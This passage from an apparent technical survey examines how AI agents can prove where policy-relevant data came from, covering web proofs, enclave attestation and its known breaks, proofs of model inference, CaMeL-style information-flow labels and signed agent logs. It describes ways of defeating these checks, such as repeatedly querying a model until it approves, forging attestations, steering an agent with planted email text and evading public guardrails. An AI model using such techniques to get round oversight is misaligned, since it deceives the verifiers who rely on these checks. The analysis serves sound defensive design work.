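The client and the notary together hold the whole key, so if they collude they can forge a session as easily as a client that holds the whole key alone. With a relay, the notary can claim to have recorded packets that the server never sent. Someone who wasn't in the session can't detect either fraud. Grigor and colleagues assume that the notary follows the protocol, although it may try to learn what the data contains, and that nobody steals its signing key.

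The pump supplier could avoid the problem by acting as the notary itself. It knows it didn't collude with the company, so it doesn't have to trust anyone else, and it still doesn't see the budget. But the supplier has to be online when the agent queries the accounting service. The result also wouldn't convince an auditor a year later, because the supplier and the company could have invented the session together. A smart contract cannot take part in a TLS session. It can only check a notary's signature, so people who rely on the contract still have to trust the notary, as TLSNotary points out.

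If the supplier can't be the notary, it should at least decide which notaries it accepts, just as a verifier has to set a source's verification key itself. There are several ways to make the supplier less dependent on a single notary:

- *Several notaries.* The supplier accepts a balance only if, say, three of five independent notaries have signed it. A notary has to be in the session it signs, so the agent would have to repeat the query with each one, and the balance might change in between.
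- *A notary split across several operators.* They would hold the notary's share of the key jointly, and none of them could forge a session without the others. Grigor and colleagues list this as an option, but TLSNotary wrote in June 2026 that it was not yet practical.
- *Deposits.* Notaries put up money that they lose if they cheat. Opacity Labs has built a system of this kind. It still needs a way to catch them, which is hard because a forged session looks just like a genuine one.
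- *Trusted hardware.* The notary's program runs in an enclave. In tests by Grigor and colleagues, this made a conversation of 32 messages about 12% slower.

TLSNotary says its protocol does not solve the oracle problem by itself. When the stakes are high, it recommends combining the protocol with a dedicated oracle protocol.

### Choosing which answer to show

An honest notary can't stop a client from being selective. A web proof shows that the server gave this answer, but not how many others the client received and threw away. This matters most when the answers vary. Suppose a policy requires an AI model to approve each order, and the model wrongly approves a certain bad order one time in ten. If the agent asks 20 times, the chance of getting at least one approval is

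1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The agent can then present a genuine proof of a genuine approval. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that a host can choose which outputs to reveal. Binding Agent ID partly addresses this by chaining proofs. Each turn's proof verifies the one before it, so nobody can cut an unwelcome answer out of the middle of a conversation. But the host could still abandon the whole conversation and start another.

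The supplier could solve this by acting as the notary and allowing one session per order. This works if the model's answers are unpredictable. It doesn't work for a bank balance, because the agent can check the balance in an ordinary session first and contact the notary only when it is high enough. Waiting until the money is there is harmless, but the company could also move 10,000 euros into the account, obtain the proof and move the money back out. The policy could instead use the lowest balance of the past week, if the bank reports it.

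### Pages that differ by user

Many web pages show different data depending on who is logged in. If the maintenance department has 2,000 euros left and the sales department has 50,000, the agent could log in with the sales department's account. The proof would correctly show that the accounting service reported 50,000 euros. The supplier couldn't see which department's budget this was, because the request contains the login details and the agent has a good reason to hide them.

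The proof therefore has to cover the account's identity as well as the figure. This is easy if the answer contains the department's name, because the agent can reveal the name and hide the rest. If it doesn't, the agent could request the account's profile page in the same session and prove that both requests used the same login. A website may also vary its pages by the visitor's location, in which case a relay would get the version for the notary's location, not the client's.

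### A field lifted out of its surroundings

Revealing only part of an answer can mislead even when every revealed character is genuine. Suppose the accounting service reports a monthly budget of 12,000 euros, with 10,000 spent and 2,000 remaining. The agent could reveal the 12,000, hide its label, and tell the supplier that 12,000 euros remain. TLSNotary notes that trust in one of its proofs depends partly on whether the redactions are valid, which the notary's signature can't establish.

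Fixing the rules for reading web data in advance stops an agent from reinterpreting the data later. In the system by Grigor and colleagues, the agent's identity document contains a hash of the program that extracts each answer, so the agent can't decide afterwards that another number is the balance. The document also fixes the program that builds the request, so the agent can't substitute a more convenient one.

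A carelessly written extraction program can take a false figure from a genuine page. Suppose it searches the page for the words "remaining budget" and takes the number that follows. If employees can add notes to invoices, one of them could write "remaining budget 12,000" in a note near the top, and the program could take that number instead of the real one. A safer program would read the structure of the server's response and accept the figure only from the right field.

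### Security reviews and newer versions of TLS

TLSNotary is still changing. PSE, the Ethereum Foundation team behind it, lists an internal security review with AI-assisted tools as in progress on its roadmap. An internal review is useful but does not replace an independent audit. The redirection attack on relays has been public since the DECO paper analysed it in an appendix.

TLSNotary also works only with TLS 1.2, and PSE has paused work on support for the newer TLS 1.3. Nearly all servers still accept 1.2, but an agent could no longer use TLSNotary with a website that dropped 1.2. A powerful enough quantum computer could also break both the handshake and the computation between client and notary. Websites can switch to handshakes that resist such attacks, but the client and notary would then have to carry out the new handshake jointly. IPTF, a group that publishes design guidance on ethereum.org,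 calls this an unsolved problem for current designs.

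## Can trusted hardware vouch for what was read?

A program in an enclave can fetch data over an ordinary encrypted connection and sign what it received. The source doesn't have to sign anything, and no notary has to join the session. Instead, the verifier relies on the processor's manufacturer, and often on a cloud provider, to isolate the program and identify it correctly. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found several ways to defeat this protection, some of which need only cheap equipment and access to the machine.

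### How an enclave identifies its program

An *enclave* is an isolated area of a processor that runs code its host is not supposed to read or alter. The host is the rest of the computer, including its operating system and whoever administers it. Researchers usually call enclaves trusted execution environments, or TEEs. Phones use them to protect biometric data and cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". Current server versions, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, isolate an entire virtual machine, so ordinary software can run in them unchanged.

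When a program starts in an enclave, the platform computes a hash of it, called the *measurement*. Changing a single line of the program changes the measurement. The program can then request an *attestation*, a statement signed with a hardware-backed key that the host can't access. The attestation contains the measurement and a short field that the program fills in.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* sets out how a program can use this field. Suppose a program *f* takes a public input *x* and a secret input *s*, and produces the output *r*. Then

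r = f(x, s)

d = Hash(x, r)

σ = Sign(hardware key, (m, d))

Here *m* is the measurement of *f*, and *d* goes into the free field. The verifier checks the signature against the platform's published certificates, compares *m* with the measurement it expects, and recomputes *d*. If everything matches, the verifier knows that *f* produced *r* from *x* and an input hidden from the verifier.

The measurement is useful only if somebody has examined the measured program, so developers usually publish the source code and the verifier computes the expected measurement from it.

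### Fetching data inside the enclave

To turn an enclave into an oracle, developers put the web request into the measured program. Town Crier, a system for smart contracts published in 2016, was the first to do this, according to Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026), in *πCreds*. For the client's share order, such an oracle could work as follows:

1. When the program starts, it generates a key pair inside the enclave. It puts a hash of the public key into the free field of an attestation.
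2. It connects to the order system over TLS and checks the system's certificate.
3. It reads the order's value and signs it with its private key.
4. The risk agent checks the attestation and then the signature on the value.

An ordinary client could use the session key to forge a record. Here the key stays inside the enclave, and the measured program contains no code for forging records. The trading agent's side can run the program but can't access the key. This arrangement is also faster than a web proof.

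Breckenridge and colleagues also put a language model in the enclave, so one attestation covers both the fetch and the model's inference. This is useful when the policy depends on a judgment, such as whether a client has a stable income. A zero-knowledge proof would be far too slow here. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes for one output from a model with 13 billion parameters.

In one example, the program fetches a person's bank transactions and payroll emails, and the model concludes that the income comes from employment and has been stable. The program then issues a signed credential containing the prompt, the answer, the sources and the attestation. Anyone can check the credential without contacting the enclave. The configuration fixes the prompt, the model and the permitted websites in advance, so the person can't substitute a more favourable question or an invented bank. But the example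 doesn't name the account holder, so the person could use a friend's account, as they could with a web proof.

The prototype runs on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip in Google's cloud. Google, not Intel, signs the attestation, and verifiers also rely on Google's build service to confirm that the running program matches the published code. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that anyone could check this match independently if building the same source code always produced an identical file.

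### A correct run of a model that is wrong

The attestation shows that the model ran on the fetched data, but the model's answer can still be wrong. Breckenridge and colleagues asked small open models for the highest price in a list of 50 purchases, and the best was right 83% of the time. Ordinary code would get this right every time, and the researchers recommend it for such questions.

Judgments are harder to test because there may be no correct answer to compare them with. Breckenridge and colleagues tested a score from 0 to 10 for how well somebody knows electronics, based on their Amazon purchases. They used the answers of three leading models as the reference, and the small model they chose differed from those answers by 0.45 points on average.

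They then simulated a buyer who adds genuine purchases to mislead the model. The average error rose to 1.24 points when the buyer had 20 dollars to spend and to 1.75 with 100 dollars, even though the fetched data was authentic every time. Their search for misleading purchases was fairly simple, so a determined buyer could probably cause larger errors. But a buyer who could insert any text could push the score much further for free, so the restriction to real purchases does help.

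The model can also leak private data through its answer. A verifier who supplies a specially trained model could make scores end in 0 for women and in 5 for men. When the scores had to stay within five points of the honest answer on a 100-point scale, this method identified the buyer's gender only 55% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer free-text answers would leave more room to hide information.

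### Binding an attestation to a conformance proof

In the optional extension of Gopalakrishna's gateway, the prover runs in an enclave, and the gateway receives an attestation together with the range proof. If these were two unrelated documents, an attacker could combine a genuine attestation with a proof made somewhere else. Gopalakrishna therefore makes each depend on the other:

1. The gateway issues a nonce for the request.
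2. The program in the enclave reads the amount *v* from the order system and commits to it with C = vG + rH.
3. The program requests an attestation that contains the nonce and, in its free field, the hash

   SHA-384(C ‖ predicate ‖ version ‖ nonce ‖ action)

The sign ‖ joins the parts. The *predicate* is the rule's name, and the *action* is the order's reference. The program then computes *h* = SHA-256(attestation) and makes a range proof that depends on *h*.

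Step 4 relies on how the prover gets its challenges. In an interactive proof, the verifier sends random challenges that the prover can't predict. In a one-message proof, the prover instead computes them by hashing a running record, the *transcript*, which here begins with the request details and *h*. If somebody replaces the attestation, *h* changes, so the challenges change and the prover's old answers no longer fit them.

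The hash in the attestation prevents the trading agent's firm from lying about the amount. Without that hash, the firm could run the approved program on the $12.5 million order and keep the attestation. It could then commit to $7.35 million outside the enclave and make a proof that depends on the hash of the attestation. The gateway would find a genuine attestation and a valid proof, even though the approved program never produced that commitment.

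Including the hash *h* in the proof's transcript prevents an intermediary from replacing the attestation. Without *h*, a relay between the two agents could remove the attestation or substitute one from another program that copies the expected hash into the free field. With *h* included, the relay would have to make a new proof, which it can't do without *v* and *r*.

Gopalakrishna calls both directions necessary, but the hash in the attestation matters more. A gateway that accepts only one approved program would reject the relay's replacement even without the hash in the proof. The hash in the proof becomes more important when a gateway accepts any program, or when an auditor wants to know which attestation the prover used.

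The attestation and the proof must share one nonce, and it must expire at the same time for both. With separate nonces, an attacker could pair a fresh attestation with an older proof that had not yet expired, or a fresh proof with an older attestation.

The gateway also needs a record of which program to accept. Gopalakrishna treats the approved program's measurement as a separate policy. It sits in the same registry as the 10 million dollar cap, has a version number, and needs a signature from the same governance key. An attacker who takes over an agent would therefore find it no easier to replace the approved program than to raise the cap.

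The gateway then goes through six steps:

1. Check the attestation's signature back to the root of trust.
2. Compare the measurement with the approved one, if the registry contains one.
3. Check that the nonce is the one it issued.
4. Recompute the hash in the free field and compare.
5. Verify the range proof with *h* in its transcript.
6. Record a hash of the attestation in the audit log.

### What the tests cover

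Gopalakrishna timed the range proof on a single virtual processor without an enclave. The 608-byte proof took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 millisecond to verify. The order cap needs two such range statements, so the full check takes somewhat longer.

The extension has 21 unit tests and runs over both MCP and A2A, but only with a mock attestation authority. The mock is software that signs attestations with a key anyone can derive, so anyone could forge them. Gopalakrishna says that the mock establishes no security property. The tests show that the two hashes fit together and that the gateway rejects a document that fails any of its checks, but not that an attacker who controls the computer would fail.

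Real hardware will also be slower. In the tests for *Proof-of-Guardrail*, an attestation from Amazon's Nitro Enclaves took 98 milliseconds to generate, about 16 times as long as the range proof, and 5 milliseconds to verify, about 5 times as long. Gopalakrishna expects the attestation to take up several kilobytes, far more than the proof. Each new build of the prover also has a new measurement, which somebody must approve and sign before the gateway will accept it.

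In an early version, the prover always included *h*, but the gateway expected it only if the registry contained an approved measurement. Without one, the gateway rejected every proof. The unit tests missed this, but a run of the whole system found it. A company that adds attestation gradually could easily make the same mistake, because a proof made with *h* never verifies if the gateway checks it without *h*.

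### What the program was fed

An attestation identifies the program, but even an approved program might have received false data. A Nitro Enclave has no network connection of its own, so everything it reads from the order system passes through the host. If the trading firm runs the host, that data passes through a party with a reason to lie.

A host that handles the TLS connection can change the decrypted amount from $12.5 million to $7.35 million before passing it to the enclave. The approved program then commits to the false amount, the hardware issues a genuine attestation, and the gateway accepts both. Gopalakrishna therefore requires the TLS connection to end inside the enclave, so that the host relays only data it can neither read nor alter.

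This isn't enough if the host can choose which system the program connects to, because TLS protects a connection to a fake order system as well as it protects a connection to the real one. The program also needs a *trust anchor*, a certificate or key for identifying the real source. If the program loads the anchor from a file on the host, the firm can substitute its own anchor and run a fake order system that reports whatever the firm wants. The anchor therefore has to be part of the measured program, so that any change to it changes the measurement.

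If the order system also requires a password or another credential, Gopalakrishna would release it only to an enclave with the right attestation, so the host never has it. Under these conditions, the host can delay or block the data but not change it. Gopalakrishna has specified this arrangement but not tested it.

If the anchor fixed in the program is the order system's own certificate, each renewal requires a new build and a new signature from the governance team. The issuing authority's certificate would change less often, but the program would then have to trust that authority not to issue a certificate for a fake order system.

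Somebody also has to check that the program queries the right order. The attestation contains the order's reference, but this helps only if the program uses the same reference in its query. A program that took the two references from different places could read a small order and attest to a large one. The measurement would match the approved one either way, so reviewers have to catch the mistake in the code.

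### Proof that a safety filter ran

With *Proof-of-Guardrail*, an agent's developer can show by attestation that a promised safety filter, or guardrail, ran. The enclave runs a public program that contains the filter and later takes the developer's private agent as secret input. The program passes everything the agent receives and produces through the filter. With each answer, the user can get an attestation that links the question and the answer to this program. The user can then check, without seeing the developer's prompts, that the filter ran.

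The developers tried this with agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They altered the filter's code in ten trials, the attestation in a hundred and the answer in another hundred, and verification failed every time. Running in the enclave slowed the filters and the agent's answers by 25% to 38%. The developers report an average of 34%, although the four figures in their table average 30%. The enclave also needed a larger machine, which cost 19 cents an hour instead of about one cent.

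They warn against presenting such a proof as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters they used, caught only 54% of unsafe messages in their test. Since the filter has to be public, a malicious developer can study it for wording that gets past it. In their example, a financial news agent gives false advice with a valid proof attached. The agent could also attack the filter from inside if it can run commands in the enclave, so they suggest letting the developer supply only text prompts.

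The experiment also relies on a service outside the enclave. The program in the enclave requested Llama Guard's verdict on each message from OpenRouter. The program can check that it has reached the real OpenRouter, but the attestation doesn't show which model produced the verdict. The paper leaves it to the verifier to decide whether to trust such services. For a conformance proof, the verdict would be part of the context, and the verifier would need separate evidence for it.

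### Attacks by someone who has the machine

All of this depends on the attestation key staying secret. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that the key can be exposed even on fully updated Intel servers. Processors encrypt an enclave's data before sending it to memory, but on servers the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Anyone who can watch the traffic between processor and memory can therefore deduce secrets from repeated ciphertexts.

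Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for the attack at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues carried it out for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts and basic soldering tools. They extracted an Intel attestation key and could then sign an attestation for any program, whether or not it ran in an enclave. They also ran AI workloads without any protection and passed Nvidia's check for protected graphics chips by presenting an attestation from a different computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that one of the team's forged attestations contained meaningless measurements and still verified at Intel's highest trust level.

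With such a key, the trading firm could defeat Gopalakrishna's construction while all six of the gateway's steps still succeeded. It would commit to $7.35 million, forge an attestation containing the approved measurement and the right hash, and make an ordinary range proof that depends on that attestation.

The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop this kind of attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks remain out of scope, as were WireTap and Battering RAM, two similar attacks on older memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise announces no fixes. Intel has indicated that an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. AMD did provide updates against a different physical attack, on its security processor, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*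 calls that attack out of scope.

This position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, where the cloud company's customers can't open the servers. It is much less reassuring if the trading firm keeps the server in its own basement. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain projects, which let anyone with a valid attestation join, wherever the machine is. Some of these projects have since started checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting only specific processors known to be in safe places.

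### Attacks through software

Software attacks are harder for the manufacturers to dismiss, because enclaves are supposed to stay secure even if all the host's software is hostile. Many of the flaws these attacks exploit can be fixed. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes one that could let a host's administrator interfere with a protected virtual machine. AMD released new firmware and listed the minimum version that verifiers should require in an attestation. Breckenridge and colleagues also tell verifiers to enforce a minimum version, since a credential from a compromised enclave stays valid after the flaw is fixed.

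That advice assumes the version number is genuine. AMD derives each attestation key from a secret in the chip and the firmware version, so that a machine with old firmware can't sign as if it had newer firmware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract this secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, which let them forge attestations for any firmware version. AMD lists a minimum version for Milan, but on an affected chip an attacker could report that version regardless of the firmware installed.

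AMD's internal expert replied that no action was necessary, because the attack first requires another attack, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. Shen and Qin confirmed this dependency. But AMD introduced the version-dependent keys to protect attestations for new firmware from flaws in old firmware, so the keys were meant to contain attacks like this one, which begins with old firmware. Shen and Qin tested only Milan, and their result doesn't show that later generations have the same weakness. A cautious verifier might accept attestations only from later generations.

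The host can also attack through a *side channel*, inferring the enclave's data from something it can observe, such as which parts of memory the program uses. AMD's *TDXRay* responds to a 2026 study that tracked such patterns on Intel's TDX. AMD considers the techniques known and outside what its own enclaves protect against, and advises programmers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. For the share order, a side channel would normally let the host learn the amount but not change it. If the leaked secret is a signing key, the attack is as serious as the others.

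### Who should run the enclave?

An enclave is most useful to a risk agent when someone other than the trading firm holds the machine. A cloud company is the obvious choice, and both *πCreds* and *Proof-of-Guardrail* assume one. The risk agent then has to trust the cloud company much as it would trust a notary for a web proof. A cloud employee who colluded with the trading firm could get at the hardware, but the firm's own staff could not.

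The enclave could also skip the zero-knowledge proof, check the order against the cap and sign the word "allowed". But if somebody breaks that enclave, its signature no longer shows that the order is within the cap. With Gopalakrishna's construction, the range proof would still show that the committed amount is within the cap even then, and the commitment would remain for an audit, but the risk agent would no longer know whether the amount came from the order system.

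## Does evidence of origin survive the agent's own handling of the data?

A signature or web proof covers the exact data that a source sent. An agent usually changes that data before the policy check, so the signature or proof no longer matches what the agent uses.

Suppose the client's share order is worth $12.5 million, which is over the cap, and the trading agent handles it like this:

1. The order system returns a record with the fields order: 4711, value_cents: 1250000000 and time: 14:05, and signs it.
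2. The agent's language model reads the record together with an email in which the client writes that the order is down to $7.35 million. In fact the client has not changed the order.
3. The model writes a summary: "Order 4711, reduced to $7.35 million."
4. The agent saves the summary as a note and discards the record.
5. The next morning, the agent reads the note and passes 735,000,000 to the proving program.

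The link to the order system breaks in step 3. The signature is still valid for the record, but it doesn't cover the summary, which is a different text. A summary that correctly said $12.5 million would also be unsigned, so the risk agent can't use the missing signature to tell a wrong summary from a right one.

Evidence of origin first becomes hard to preserve in step 2, because a language model reads its whole context as one stream of text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that this stream can combine several sources, making it hard to decide which parts to track separately. Step 4 makes the problem worse because agents tend to trust their own memories, as the experiments with planted memories showed.

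### Taking a field by a fixed rule

The simplest repair is to keep the signed record and let the proving program take the amount from it. If *m* is the record and σ the order system's signature, the prover has to show that

Verify(vk, m, σ) = 1

Extract(m) = v

C = vG + rH and 0 ≤ v ≤ cap

*Extract* is a fixed rule, such as "take the value of the top-level field value_cents". The agent can still write a wrong summary, but the summary does not affect the proof. As with a web proof, the risk agent has to approve the rule in advance.

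Reading text inside a proof takes more work than comparing numbers. *zkLogin* (2024), a scheme for using existing logins on a blockchain, has to read a few fields from a signed login token. Encoding every rule of the JSON format would probably be very inefficient, so its proof covers only the relevant field name and value, plus the comma or closing brace that follows them. If the proof didn't check that final character, a prover could drop the last zero from 1250000000 cents and turn $12.5 million into $1.25 million.

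The shortcut works only if the token's issuer follows the JSON standard, the fields are at the top level, their values are text or true/false, and no field name contains an escaped quotation mark. An order system that writes amounts as plain numbers would need a slightly different rule.

Other designs reduce the proving work in different ways. *DECO* (2019) leaves the full parsing outside the proof and has a further shortcut for field names that occur only once in the response. *TrustedARI* starts from whichever end of the response is closer to the field, so if the field is five encrypted blocks from the start and three from the end, the proof has to cover only three. It also counts the nesting depth so that a prover can't pass off an inner field as an outer one. But *TrustedARI* makes the value public, so the design would have to change to hide the order's amount.

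Brave's *Coral* (Angel, Celi and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these special assumptions. The system proves that hidden text has a certain structure under a given grammar, and the prover can then prove facts about single fields. According to the paper, a laptop can produce such a proof for a realistic JSON response in seconds. The proof is smaller than 20 kilobytes and takes less than 70 milliseconds to check.

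### When only a language model can find the value

Some facts are not in a fixed field. The client might order by email and write "a quarter of a million shares at fifty", and a language model would have to work out the amount. The prover would then have to show that

v = F(W, x, s)

where *F* is the model's computation, *W* its weights, *x* a fixed prompt followed by the signed email, and *s* the seed for any random choices.

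Proving that a particular model produced an output now takes much less computing time. The 15 minutes that Gopalakrishna cites for a model with 13 billion parameters are out of date, and two systems released in November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, handle larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way to check which model wrote a reply, and Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its main measurements. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reports tests of Sable on models with about 30 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses an older system, zkLLM, as its baseline.

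| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
| Proving time | 388 s per inference | About 110 tokens per second | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens |
| Compared with running the model | Not given | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of the proof | 183 kB | 18.78 MB | 134.8 MiB |
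| Time to check | 2.4 s | 17 s on 24 threads | 19 s on one core |
| Zero-knowledge? | Yes | Yes | No |

The tests used different hardware and different definitions of running cost, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which would be trivial for an order worth millions but not for an agent that makes thousands of small decisions a day.

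The proofs also differ in how much of the model's output they check. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only a single token, the model's most likely next one, while an amount usually takes several. An optional setting checks a whole reply, but against a looser standard. Sable checks every token, including those chosen at random, but its proof reveals some information about the computation, so it isn't suitable for hiding the client's order.

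Both systems replace the ordinary model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because floating-point results can change with the hardware's batch size. In Solberg's test on Qwen2.5, the whole-number version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A firm therefore has to test the whole-number version it proves, even if it is used to the original.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the ordinary model and checks random samples of its work instead. With the default thresholds, a cheater could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. Those thresholds may be strict enough to catch a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, but they are too loose to protect an amount that takes up three tokens, since changing one of them changes the order's size. Song also states that the system does not ensure that results from outside tools are true.

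Neither an exact proof nor an attestation shows that the model's answer is right. Where a structured record exists, it is better to let the model decide which order to look up and have a fixed rule read the amount from the record.

### Labels that follow each value

An agent that combines many values needs to keep track of where each came from. *Information-flow control* is an old technique from computer security that attaches labels to data. An integrity label lists the sources that influenced a value, and a confidentiality label says who may see it. When a program computes a new value from *x* and *y*, the result gets the sources of both:

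L(f(x, y)) = L(x) ∪ L(y)

The value of an order is the share count times the price. If the share count comes from the order system and the price from the exchange, the value's label is {order system, exchange}. A policy can require that the value have no other sources. If the agent instead takes the share count from the client's email, the label becomes {email, exchange}, and the software blocks the call to the proving program.

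Language models make this difficult because any part of a model's output may depend on anything in its context. The output therefore gets the labels of everything the model has read. If the agent reads one email from a stranger, it may no longer be allowed to do anything important.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) avoids this problem with two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. For the share order, the program would fetch the record, have the quarantined model summarise the email, and pass the record's amount to the prover, so the email could corrupt the summary but not the amount.

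FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, also checks labels before tool calls but gives the planning model more freedom. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that CaMeL's plan can't depend on results that arrive while it runs, whereas the model in FIDES may look inside a stored value. But its context then takes on that value's labels, which restricts what the model can do afterwards.

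Few attacks using planted instructions succeed against CaMeL in benchmark tests. On AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that CaMeL and the paper's own system, ELBA, each resisted all 105 attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted the benchmark to teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it.

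CaMeL's protection lowered agents' success rate on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points.

These results are much weaker evidence about false data. CaMeL achieved them with its policies switched off, so the tests measured whether planted text could make an agent take additional actions. They didn't test a rule that an amount has to come from the order system. If the plan is to submit the order when it is within the cap, a false amount leads the agent to the wrong branch of the plan without any additional action. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *branch steering* and don't count it as a violation.

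A correctly written policy on sources would stop an amount that came from the email. *SPA* (2026) notes that CaMeL's guarantees depend on complete and correct policies for each tool. If the firm restricts where the amount can come from but forgets to do the same for the order number, text from the email could direct the agent to a smaller order.

Newer systems try to make labels less restrictive or use them in more places. According to *APPA* (2026), Prudentia builds on FIDES and shows the labels and policies to the model, which can then take them into account when planning. The agent can also endorse untrusted data or ask a person to approve it. Endorsement is convenient but risky here, because an agent that treats the client's email as reliable might endorse it. MemLineage tracks origins through long-term memory, which would have kept the "email" label on the note in step 4. According to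 *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources influenced a tool's sensitive arguments.

A label shows which sources influenced a value, but not whether the value is correct. If the quarantined model reads the signed record and mistakes cents for dollars, the wrong amount will still be labeled as coming from the order system. To prevent this, the policy would have to allow only values taken directly from the record or derived from it through approved calculations.

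The risk agent also can't see the labels. They exist in software that the trading firm runs, so the firm could change "email" to "order system". To rely on the labels, the risk agent would need an attestation that the approved interpreter ran in an enclave. The interpreter should assign the label "order system" only after checking the order system's signature.

### A signed record of what the agent read

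A company can also log everything an agent reads and does, so that an auditor can later find the step where a number changed. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, propose a design with four main parts:

- The *Planner*, which includes the language model, proposes actions. The others don't trust it.
- The *Gateway* allows or denies each action and signs its decision.
- The *Effector* carries out allowed actions and is the only part with the credentials to change anything.
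- The *Recorder* signs each event and adds the time and a hash of the previous event.

Each event contains a hash of its input. The inputs, such as tool responses and document excerpts, go into a separate store for replay. If somebody later replaced the order system's response, it would no longer match the hash in the event. In the share order, an auditor could see that the agent had received 1,250,000,000 at 14:05 and submitted 735,000,000 the next morning. A validator checks the whole record, and the system issues a certificate only if the record passes.

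Rhodes and Kang are unusually clear about what has to hold for this to work. They list seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A1 | Nobody can forge the Gateway's or Recorder's signatures |
| A2 | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash |
| A3 | There is a single logical Gateway, and its key is safe |
| A4 | The Recorder's key is safe |
| A5 | Every lasting effect enters the record before it happens |
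| A6 | Every step declares all the data it depends on |
| A7 | The Recorder's clock never runs backwards |

If the keys are safe, the probability that an attacker gets a false record past the validator is at most

negligible + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The first term covers broken cryptography. The other terms are the probabilities that A5, A6 and A7 fail, and they depend on how well the company runs the system. Rhodes and Kang give no values for them.

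They do offer a way to secure A5. If only the Effector can change anything, and it must wait for the Recorder's acknowledgment first, every change will be recorded. A6 is harder to ensure. If a step reads the client's email without declaring it, the record still passes every check, so the validator can't discover the omission from the record alone. The auditor would see that the input amount was right and the output amount was wrong, but not the reason.

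Replay has a similar weakness. It depends on the same inputs always leading to the same next step, which is often untrue of language models. An auditor might have to take the model's output from the record instead of recomputing it.

The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, increasing the running time by 66% for a very short task and 4.4% for a batch of 50 parallel tasks. It rejected every altered record in 10,000 trials per attack, but Rhodes and Kang say this shows only that the mechanism works, not that it is secure, because the attackers had no stolen keys. A typical record of eight events was 1.1 kilobytes. The paper is inconsistent about whether this includes the saved inputs, which could be ten to a hundred times larger for an agent with a long context.

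How far an outsider can trust the record depends largely on who holds the Recorder's key. If the trading firm holds it, the risk agent has a detailed and orderly record that the firm could have invented. An independent Recorder would be more convincing, but it would have to receive the data directly from the tools, not from the agent.

### Proving that nothing is missing

None of these remedies stops a prover from showing one genuine record and hiding another. In the example of the 9,600-euro pump order, suppose the accounting service signs each invoice separately. The maintenance department has a monthly budget of 12,000 euros and two invoices, for 2,000 and 8,000 euros. If the company shows only the first invoice, the department seems to have 10,000 euros left, enough for the pump, when it really has 2,000. The signature is still valid, the extraction is correct and the label names the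 right source.

The service can prevent this by committing to the full list. It sorts the month's invoices by department and number:

| Position | Department | Invoice | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logistics | 31 | 900 euros |
| 2 | Maintenance | 12 | 2,000 euros |
| 3 | Maintenance | 17 | 8,000 euros |
| 4 | Sales | 8 | 2,500 euros |

It then hashes each entry to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, and combines the hashes in pairs:

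h₁₂ = Hash(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = Hash(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = Hash(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

This structure is called a Merkle tree. The service signs the root together with the month and the number of entries. To prove that Maintenance 12 is in position 2, the company supplies that invoice along with h₁ and h₃₄. The verifier hashes the invoice to get h₂, combines it with h₁ and then with h₃₄, and compares the result with the signed root. The order in which the verifier combines the hashes determines the invoice's position.

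To prove that the list of maintenance invoices is complete, the company also has to show the entries on either side, Logistics 31 in position 1 and Sales 8 in position 4. Because the list is in order, any maintenance invoice must be between them, and the company has to fill both positions 2 and 3. If it hides invoice 17, it has nothing to put in position 3. It can't move Sales 8 up without changing the root, and it has no signature on a different root. The total is therefore 10,000 euros, which leaves only 2,000, so the pump order fails.

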